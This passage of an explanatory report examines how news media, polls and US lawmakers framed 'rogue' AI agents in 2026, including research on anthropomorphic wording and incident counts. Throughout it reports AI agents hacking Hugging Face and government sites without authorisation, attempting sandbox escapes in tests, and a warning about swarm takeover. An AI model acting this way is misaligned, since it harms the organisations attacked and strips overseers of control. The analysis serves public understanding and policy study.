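The published headline has the omissions Eryk Salvaggio complained about. Bitdefender, a security company, quoted his remark that the phrase lets a writer leave out that OpenAI removed its own cybersecurity blocks. Willison's "accidental" fixes the third version by making clear that nobody meant it to happen. NPR's headline, which ran as WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, kept the human term but presented it as the company's own account.

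The mechanical version is the worst for accountability because it leaves out both the company and the models. "OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in a test with safeguards reduced" would have fitted the space, and everything in it was public by 22 July.

### Does the wording move the blame?

Researchers have claimed for years that describing AI in human terms shifts blame from companies to machines. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) called this an "accountability shift" and said it may happen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the concern and gives a hypothetical example of companies evading blame by blaming their agents. Several experiments have tested parts of the claim, and the results give it little support.

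The study closest to a news story is Petersen and Almor (2025), *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. In it, 122 students at the University of South Carolina each read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, the company's role came first and the recommendation "was generated by" the program. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were.

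Petersen and Almor report that students held the company less responsible when the wording made the AI the agent. The p-value was 0.036, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result about one time in 28. But the company's average rating was slightly higher when the AI was the agent (72) than when it was an instrument (69), though chance could easily produce a three-point gap in a group this small. The reported effect appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for the students' experience with AI. Petersen and Almor defend the model on the grounds that the ratings were bunched at 0, 50 and 100, which makes averages a poor summary. Even so, the finding depends so much on the method that it should be replicated before anyone bases a style guide on it.

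A larger experiment found almost no effect from wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 Americans, 718 of whom read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles used human terms, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other half used terms such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible they were for invented harms. In this ranking, the AI could move up only if the user or developer moved down.

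Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". This method can provide evidence that an effect is absent, whereas older tests can only fail to find an effect. When they combined the results for the two kinds of technology, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including developers' responsibility, and were inconclusive on the other.

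The remaining 97 people read articles on catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading could change minds, though their ranking of developers didn't noticeably change. They also described AI in more human terms in their own writing afterwards, so alarm may be more a cause of such language than a result of it.

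*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found that wording did shift responsibility, but in a direction the critics don't predict. About 320 people read about a picture made with AI, and the text described the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist itself. People who read the second description gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the algorithm, and less to the human artist. If news readers respond in the same way, describing an agent in human terms would make them hold its user less responsible and its builder more responsible, and in July OpenAI was both.

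The other studies mostly agree that people can blame a machine more without blaming its maker less. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, reports three studies in which people who saw a mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for wrongdoing, and warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause. Adding a developer to the story lowered the human user's causal ratings but barely changed the AI's. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* compared a humanised and a mechanical account of an AI adviser whose bad medical advice cost someone money, and found that the difference in wording had no significant effect.

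None of these experiments used a report of a real break-in or the word "rogue", and Hou and colleagues deliberately chose neutral explanatory articles. The experiments also tested only a single reading, so they can't show the effect of hundreds of headlines over a summer, and even a small effect could matter across millions of readers. Someone could test the phrase directly by showing the headlines in the table to random groups and asking who should pay Hugging Face's costs. "Went rogue" is a poor headline because it omits the test and the safeguards, but without such an experiment, the claim that it protects OpenAI from blame is still a guess.

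### How often reporters use human terms

The complaint also assumes that reporters use such language constantly. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues at Iowa State University searched a large collection of news articles for verbs of thinking and knowing with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as the subject. They found these combinations rarer than people assume. Some of the examples they found didn't humanise AI, since saying that AI "needs" data is like saying that a car needs petrol.

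*AnthroScore* (2024) seems to point the other way. It estimates how much a sentence treats a technical system as a person, based on whether a language model is more likely to replace the system's name with "he" or "she" than with "it". News headlines scored higher than research paper summaries, and the verbs that distinguished the highest-scoring headlines included "beat", "hire" and "fool".

Both findings can be true. *AnthroScore* compares headlines with research papers, which are dry, while the Iowa State study counts words across whole articles. Human terms could be rare in the articles but common in the headlines, which everybody reads. A search for mental verbs would also miss most of the language in coverage from the summer of 2026, because "escape", "break out" and "go rogue" aren't verbs of thinking.

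### A shared vocabulary

Some of these words are technical terms that sound different outside the profession. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models "escaped their sandbox", a standard phrase to an engineer that might have made other readers picture a prison. Brookings explains that "agent" was also a technical term, which early AI researchers used for any system that selects actions to optimise a measure of performance.

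Officials tend to choose less colourful words. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers loss of control and misalignment. NIST, the American standards institute, calls a kind of prompt injection "agent hijacking". The exception is "super intelligence", which the White House put in the title of its September 2026 accord with AI companies.

| Term | Origin | Implication | Use in official documents |
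|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | A vagrant in the sixteenth century, later an elephant living apart from its herd | The agent turned against its owners | AISI preferred "unsanctioned"; the OECD's incident database has "rogue" in a title |
| Escape | Prisoners; in computing, a program leaving its isolated environment | The agent was held and longed to get out | AISI stressed that no model had escaped |
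| Containment | Reactors, epidemics and cold war policy | The contents are dangerous and the walls are what matters | Senator Blunt Rochester's letter asked for containment requirements |
| Swarm | Bees, then robots that coordinate without a leader | Many separate minds with one purpose | Common in military papers about drones |
| Hijack | American slang of the 1920s for robbing lorries | An outsider took over a blameless agent | NIST's "agent hijacking" |
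| Misalignment | Wheels and machine parts | A fault in the model that its developers could adjust | The EU code of practice |
| Loss of control | Accident reports on cars and aircraft | Somebody had control and should have kept it | A named risk in the EU code of practice |
| "Super intelligence" | Philosophy and science fiction, popularised by Nick Bostrom's book of 2014 | AI that outthinks people is here or close | The title of the White House accord |

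## How much attention the danger received in the news and among the public

Most people will never read a log of what an AI agent did, so they judge how dangerous agents are largely from the news. Reporters can't cover incidents as they happen or in proportion to the harm, because they usually learn of an incident only when a company announces it. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list of 59 public incidents compiled by the security company Manifold Security, in which the median delay between an agent's first action and the announcement was 70 days. The number of alarming stories in a month may therefore be a poor guide to what agents did that month.

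### What the incident databases count

Two of the main databases for tracking harm from AI take their entries from the news. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the total in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 had passed the total for 2024. Newspapers also assigned more reporters to AI in those years, which would have raised the total even if AI had caused no more harm.

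The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 events that had caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the database draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.

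The monitor also shows incidents as a share of all AI news, to account for reporters' growing interest in AI. According to its front page, incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". In a conference presentation, the OECD team behind the monitor called the share stable. Neither description is evidence that reports of harm have grown faster than AI news overall. But the share also falls when companies announce more products, so it doesn't measure safety.

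Some of the entries have little to do with security. Those for 9 and 10 November 2026 include an airline's plan to cut 850 jobs and Norway's restrictions on new data centres. Another is about a law professor who got his or her lecture notes back after Claude deleted them during a routine edit. That deletion counts as one incident, the same as an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian health department website. The break-in happened in June, but its entry is dated 10 November, the day Australia's prime minister announced a new regulator.

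Software writes the summaries and assigns the labels, and sometimes they conflict. One entry describes hackers in Hyderabad using AI agents, "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation beneath it classifies the event as only a hazard, on the grounds that no actual harm has occurred.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, privacy, child safety and synthetic media. Over time, some themes took a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and some took a shrinking share. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises, if reports on other themes grow faster.

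The OECD warns that the incidents in the news are probably only a subset of those that happen. The missing incidents are unlikely to be a random selection, because a faked video of a celebrity is made to be seen, while the victim of a successful prompt injection may never find out about it. A theme's share of coverage therefore depends on what reporters could see and thought worth reporting, and a small share is not evidence that the risk is small.

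### Six countries and seven kinds of risk

Reporters' choices also differ from country to country. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that mentioned a harmful effect of AI and to sort the effects into seven risk categories. An article could fall into more than one.

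Economic, social and environmental harms were the largest category overall, appearing in 44.6 percent of the South African articles but only 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Misuse, which includes cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31.1 percent in the United States to 38.6 percent in Australia. Failures of AI systems themselves were less common and had their highest shares in Israel (21.4 percent) and the United States (20 percent). The category that includes loss of human agency received the least coverage, at 9.3 percent.

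These categories don't match the storylines about agents. The misuse category sounds like the storyline of the weapon in an attacker's hands, and American outlets on the right used it most, in 43.1 percent of their articles. But some of those articles accused the government of using AI to "push a leftist agenda", while outlets on the left worried that AI would spread far-right content. Under system failures, outlets on the left wrote about crude guardrails that users could easily break, which is close to the storyline of the badly secured product, while outlets on the right wrote about humanity losing control, which is closer to the rogue agent.

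The sample also over-represents free outlets. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had listed, partly because of paywalls. The figures for the American right are based on about 460 articles.

### Whether North American reporters are unusually worried about AI

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the lessons taught by 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to keywords. The morals of the North American articles leaned towards words such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation", and away from "progress" and "cooperation".

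Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when they adjusted for whether an article's tone was positive, neutral or negative. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. They concluded that most of the difference reflects gloomier North American news in general rather than a special concern about AI.

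The adjustment compares only stories of equal tone, so it could hide a real difference in concern. The harm done in a break-in makes a story about it negative and is also the reason the story carries a warning. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their method can't establish cause and effect.

The study's other comparison is more persuasive. It added 4,000 articles that weren't mainly about AI, 1,000 from each region. In North America, articles about AI were slightly less likely to have a negative tone, with an estimated chance of 33.1 percent, compared with 40.8 percent for the added articles. But the added articles weren't a random sample of the news, because they came from the same search for "AI" and had been excluded when AI wasn't a central topic.

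Both studies cover AI in general and end in autumn 2024, before the incidents that made agents a regular news subject.

### No count of the storylines

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) comes closest to counting the storylines. The study, by CARMA, which analyses media coverage for corporate clients, tracked 16 narratives in 6,006 articles from 45 markets between January and June 2026. The top four were AI as a productivity miracle, AI in need of guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race between the United States and China. "AI is out of control" and "AI as an existential threat" were among the 16 narratives but not in the top four.

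Favourable coverage fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in the first half of 2026. The leading concern in 2025 was the loss of human oversight, but by 2026 attention had moved to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. This shift came before the attack on Hugging Face and may well have reversed after it.

Even this study can't rank the storylines about agents, because an article headed "AI is out of control" could be about an agent that disobeyed, a criminal's tool or a careless company. No published study appears to have counted them. Calling the rogue agent the leading storyline of summer 2026 is therefore a judgement, though a reasonable one given the headlines from July onwards. A search for the word "rogue" wouldn't show how common the storyline was, because critics such as Eoin Higgins use the word to reject that description.

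### Dozens of incidents or tens of thousands

In late September 2026, people also disagreed about how many incidents there had been. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that OpenAI's latest disclosures showed "dozens" of cases of agents accessing information without authorisation. On 26 September, Axios reported a far larger number in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), and said in its summary that the scale "points to control problems for AI companies".

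The two figures measure different things. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), a Turkish outlet's account of the Axios report, explains that the larger one covers any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. It includes both failed and successful attempts, and tests in which the companies tried to make the models misbehave. Some incidents happened in real-world use. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

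Security companies have also published counts. Manifold's list covers harmful actions from July 2025 to September 2026 that the agent's operator didn't intend. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits from a high count, but 188 is still a tiny fraction of the Axios figure.

| Count | Source | What counts as one | Includes cases without harm |
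|---|---|---|---|
| "Dozens" | Albanese, quoted by Anews | An agent accessing information without authorisation | Possibly |
| 59 | Manifold Security, reported by IT Brew | A publicly reported harmful action that the operator didn't intend | No |
| 188 | Cyera | Damage by an agent with no attacker involved | No |
| About 18,935 | OECD | Any kind of AI incident or hazard in the news | Yes |
| Tens of thousands | Unnamed sources, reported by Mills | A step that evaluators would consider problematic, even if it failed | Yes |

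A count of tens of thousands of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave unless readers also know how many times the companies ran them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate produces a large total. Its example is Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of certain test runs. At that rate, a million runs would yield 15,000 attempts. Anthropic said the task in those tests was impossible without escaping, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

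But a low rate isn't entirely reassuring either. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, noticed that only "most" of the incidents were said to be harmless and asked, "How about the others?" The question is fair, because if 95 percent of 20,000 incidents did no harm, the other 1,000 either did harm or hadn't been checked. His headline, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), is less careful. "Toll" implies casualties, and "has risen" suggests that agents had got worse that week, when only the number of publicly known incidents had risen. The Free Press Journal made the same mistake when it said breaches had "increased rapidly over the past few weeks", just before explaining that the incidents dated from recent months.

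Other retellings made the story more or less alarming. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* blamed "rogue AI" in its headline. It also described the agents as "self-improving", which suggests the start of a takeover, whereas Anews lists "self-prompting" among their actions. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) described the behaviour as something the companies "facilitate" for safety testing. This understates the problem, since some of the incidents happened outside tests.

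An agreed definition would make such disputes easier to settle. In August a group of technology companies drafted one, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report any incident in which an AI system got into another organisation's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. A failed attempt to leave a sandbox wouldn't count, but the agents at Hugging Face and Anthropic's six runs would. A total under these rules would therefore probably be nearer to Albanese's dozens than to the Axios figure.

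Even an agreed count of incidents would depend on what companies choose to reveal. Only 24 percent of the incidents on Manifold's list came with a full explanation of the cause, and only 12 percent came with the exact model and version.

### What Americans said they feared

Pollsters questioned Americans repeatedly that September, while these stories were in the news. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

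After a summer of headlines about rogue agents, more people still feared that someone would misuse AI than that it would act on its own. Many security specialists take the same view, although the public didn't necessarily get it from them. People have long experience of fraudsters and hostile governments, but hardly any of software that disobeys. Some people can have both fears, however, and a majority did worry about rogue agents.

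Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing. 39 percent called AI's effect on society negative, 11 percent called it positive, and the other half weren't sure or didn't answer.

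The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, when the stories about government websites were new. In the results, carried by Boston 25 News, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

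Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for that story, worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. But he also brought up *The Terminator*, in which, as he remembered it, the robots came back and killed everybody. "People relate to that," he said. A poll only about rogue AI would have recorded his fear of robots but not his greater worry about his job.

The wording of a poll question can affect the answers as much as the events that precede it. CBS found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China does. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. These answers are compatible, because someone can want their country to lead in AI and still care more about safety. But campaigners on either side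 could quote only the poll that supports their position.

### Worried, but about other things first

People can believe in a danger without considering it an important issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June. Of those polled, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters both expected extinction and left AI out of their top two.

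Voters who left AI out of their top two concerns may still care about it, since they could rank it third. People may also say "likely" to a pollster about something they have never considered and won't act on. Still, the poll shows how different the results look when people have to rank their concerns. They told AP-NORC that human control of AI is very important, which didn't require them to rate anything else lower, but putting AI in their top two means leaving something else out.

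The poll came before the attack on Hugging Face. If the summer's coverage set the public agenda as McCombs and Shaw described, the 6 percent should have risen by the autumn. Repeating the poll's question would test this better than asking whether people are worried.

### Did the coverage change anyone's mind?

Asking the same question before and after a news story can show whether opinion changed, which a single poll can't. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of respondents who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. With samples of this size, a change of less than about four points could easily be chance. The August poll also came after the first reports of the attack on Hugging Face, so the comparison can't show how those reports affected opinion.

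In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released that April, 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the 2026 poll of the same name, released on 30 March, 55 percent did. The later poll had 1,397 respondents, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called this an 11 percent increase, but the share rose by 11 percentage points, which is a 25 percent increase.

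Public opinion of AI had therefore worsened months before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone. The same polls recorded growing fears about jobs and education. More people were using AI, so some may have been judging it from experience. The stories about Moltbook and the deleted inbox came out during that period, but they were much smaller than the coverage of the summer's attacks and are unlikely to explain most of the change.

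The public also feared foreign attackers before the news that seemed to justify that fear. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported on 7 October that nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign five weeks later, few Americans still needed to be persuaded that such an attack could happen.

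CARMA paired its media study with a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. Trust in AI rose from 26 percent in 2025 to 30 percent in 2026, while coverage became more negative. CARMA offers two explanations. One is that stories presenting AI as a trusted partner may be influencing people. The other attributes the rise to people's everyday experience, since signs of trust in the media declined as public trust grew. The second explanation fits the overall tone of the coverage better, but CARMA's clients would probably prefer the first because it implies that messages from companies work.

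None of this proves that the coverage had no effect. Without the coverage, opinion of AI might have improved as more people found it useful. Comparing the 69 percent who told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed the news about a slowdown with the rest wouldn't settle the question, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Researchers could instead follow the same people for months and match their answers to what they read, as Boukes did with Dutch news about the economic crisis.

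### Whether doomsday stories crowd out other concerns

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that stories about AI ending humanity make people forget the damage it does today, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The complaint matters here because stories about rogue agents so often end in extinction.

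Three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed between groups.

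In experiments, headlines about catastrophic AI risks raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in one experiment they raised it slightly. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes.

One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, probably by chance. Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more accurate summary than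 their paper's title.

The ratings also make distraction hard to detect, because a participant can give every danger a high score. Outside an experiment, people have limited time, and reading about extinction can leave them less of it to read about a biased hiring program. The risks from agents also don't divide neatly into future catastrophe and present harm. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a real company, and many reporters described it as a preview of catastrophe. Someone who read about it might become more worried about both.

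Editors, legislators and research funders could be distracted even if readers aren't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this point in discussing Hoes and Gilardi's results, which it says weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

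*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support in the wider AI debate for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate concerns. Attention to those concerns had not fallen as talk of extinction grew, and in some cases it had grown too. But during a boom in AI news, both subjects can gain attention while one still gets less than it would have without the other. The OECD's shares can't show whether this happened, because a rise in one theme's share always means a fall in another's.

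## What each storyline contributed to the policy debate

A story can affect policy without changing public opinion first, because policymakers also follow the news and watch films. A film about a computer influenced an American president in this way more than 40 years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### WarGames at the White House

Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames*, the 1983 film that Deven Desai uses to explain the danger of goals without limits, and on 8 June that year he described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen. According to MEL Magazine, which draws on Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, nobody else there had seen it, and some of the defence experts were trying not to smirk. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen.

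Vessey gave the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former NSA analyst. Kaplan (2016) names Latham as the main author of the directive that followed in 1984, NSDD-145. It called for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's telecommunications and computers, as quoted in Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016). It also put the NSA in charge of securing private networks, although the agency was barred from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, then sponsored a law that overrode the directive.

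The link between the film, the question and the directive is plausible and specific, though the retellings mostly depend on Kaplan. But the film doesn't account for the directive's contents. Nothing in *WarGames* suggests that a spy agency should guard private computers. That idea more likely came from officials such as Latham, who had worked for that agency.

Popular versions claim much more. Augusta University (2018) says that the film "immediately kicked into gear" a set of anti-hacking bills and that six soon became law. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* says that the directive evolved into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Congress passed that Act in 1986, after a narrower version in 1984. The Act punishes intruders, whereas the directive was about protecting systems and led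 to a different law, the one that overrode it.

Congress discussed *WarGames*, and Hackcurio's *Hacker Depictions* says legislators screened it while working on the Act. But they also had a real case to consider, that of the 414s, a group of young hackers who had been breaking into computer networks. One of them, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified to a House committee on 26 September 1983. BRG's *Nervous System* describes him as a fan of the film and notes that the manager whose security he had bypassed also testified that day. In April 1984, the House Committee on Science and Technology issued a report based on hearings, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy*. Several states already had laws against computer fraud, so Congress would probably have acted eventually without the film.

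### "Rogue" in the title of a bill

In 2026, the phrase "kill switch" moved from press headlines into the title of a bill in about six weeks. On 22 July, Fortune and Deutsche Welle reported that OpenAI's models "went rogue". The next day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading developer to shut down or slow a dangerous model. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* blamed the model for the hack, while Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) named OpenAI.

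On 3 September, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported on the Stop Rogue AI Act. Its sponsors, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, wanted organisations to be able to see "rogue and dangerous AI agents operating inside their own networks", according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

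The word had changed its meaning since July, when it described agents that exceeded what their operators had authorised. The bill is mostly about agents that an organisation doesn't know it has, perhaps because an employee installed one or a vendor hid one inside other software. It would direct NIST to write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built it, monitoring what it does and cutting off its access.

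The monitoring might have helped in July, but a list of agents would not have, because OpenAI knew that it was running its agents. Gottheimer's press release quotes the security company Palo Alto Networks praising the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", which may have been an earlier title and describes the bill's contents better than the current one.

The bill's supporters also had related products to sell. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for agents. Infoblox, whose business is the domain name system that turns web addresses into numbers, praised standards built on that system. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, also supported the bill. People who think the danger is oversold would look for commercial interests like these, though such interests don't make the standards a bad idea.

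Lawler used the bill to argue against slowing down. "A pause is not a safeguard," he said in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, because a pause would not "inventory the agents already on a hospital network". He added that if America slowed down while others sped up, it would end up with "someone else's AI". The bill takes its title from the rogue agent storyline and its contents from the risky assistant storyline, while the argument used to sell it comes from the race with China, which shows that a phrase can spread without the remedy its first users had in mind.

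Reporters' use of the word "rogue" changed too. In September, the Associated Press reported that some people had called the July attack an example of AI going "rogue", and that researchers thought the term might humanise the system unnecessarily. By 4 December, the agency's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) used the word without quotation marks or a caveat, saying that frontier models had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks".

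### Pacing, and the president's answer

Soares and Krueger concluded from the rogue agent storyline that developers should slow or stop work on more capable models. AI executives, researchers and engineers asked for a mild version of this in their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same request in an essay published on 12 September.

Amodei pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and to AI's growing ability to build its successors. He also used the swarm storyline, warning that in six to 12 months' time an AI might be able to take over the whole internet with a swarm of agents. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research, according to the AP report carried in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

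Most of his plan needed other companies and governments to agree, including authoritarian ones. The part Anthropic could do alone was to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such access could make the public less dependent on a company's own account of an incident if the evaluators can publish what they find, though it would not slow anything down by itself.

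The swarm storyline contributed a warning but hardly any policy. Of the bills described here, Gottheimer's comes closest to a rule about agents communicating with one another, but the only mention of this in his press release is that organisations should be able to revoke an agent's "interactions".

On 14 September, Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His version of the storyline that the danger is oversold differs from that of other sceptics, who suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would hurt their smaller rivals. Trump thought it would ruin the companies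 asking for it. If he is right about that, their request is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and he encouraged what he called "self-policing". Auditing is a remedy that comes from the storyline about badly secured products. But companies that break the accord face no legal penalty, so it does little for people who blame carelessness for the trouble.

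The phrase "super intelligence", from the accord's title, also appears in the name of a federal body. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By late November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The 2025 change removed "Safety" from the name, well before the summer's incidents.

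The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities the bill uses to define superintelligence, including getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's July models had arguably shown the first ability but not the second. If any one of the criteria were enough, the ban might already cover existing models.

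### Reviews before release

The weapon storyline had reached the government well before July. In May, after the White House proposed compulsory vetting of new models, Anthropic gave members of the House homeland security committee a live demonstration of Mythos. But the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June told agencies to develop a voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". That would add the government to the kind of staged release Anthropic had already used for Mythos. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

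Gottheimer complained the same day that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

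MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could release a model if the government missed its review deadline. The bill therefore depends on the NSA having enough staff to meet that deadline. The bill also deals with release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so the required reviews might do nothing about dangerous internal tests.

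### Audits, reports and lawsuits

People who blame the companies want outsiders to inspect those companies and victims to be able to sue them. The main bill for inspection is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The suspension power fits the rogue agent storyline better, so the bill can appeal both to people who blame the model and to people who blame the company.

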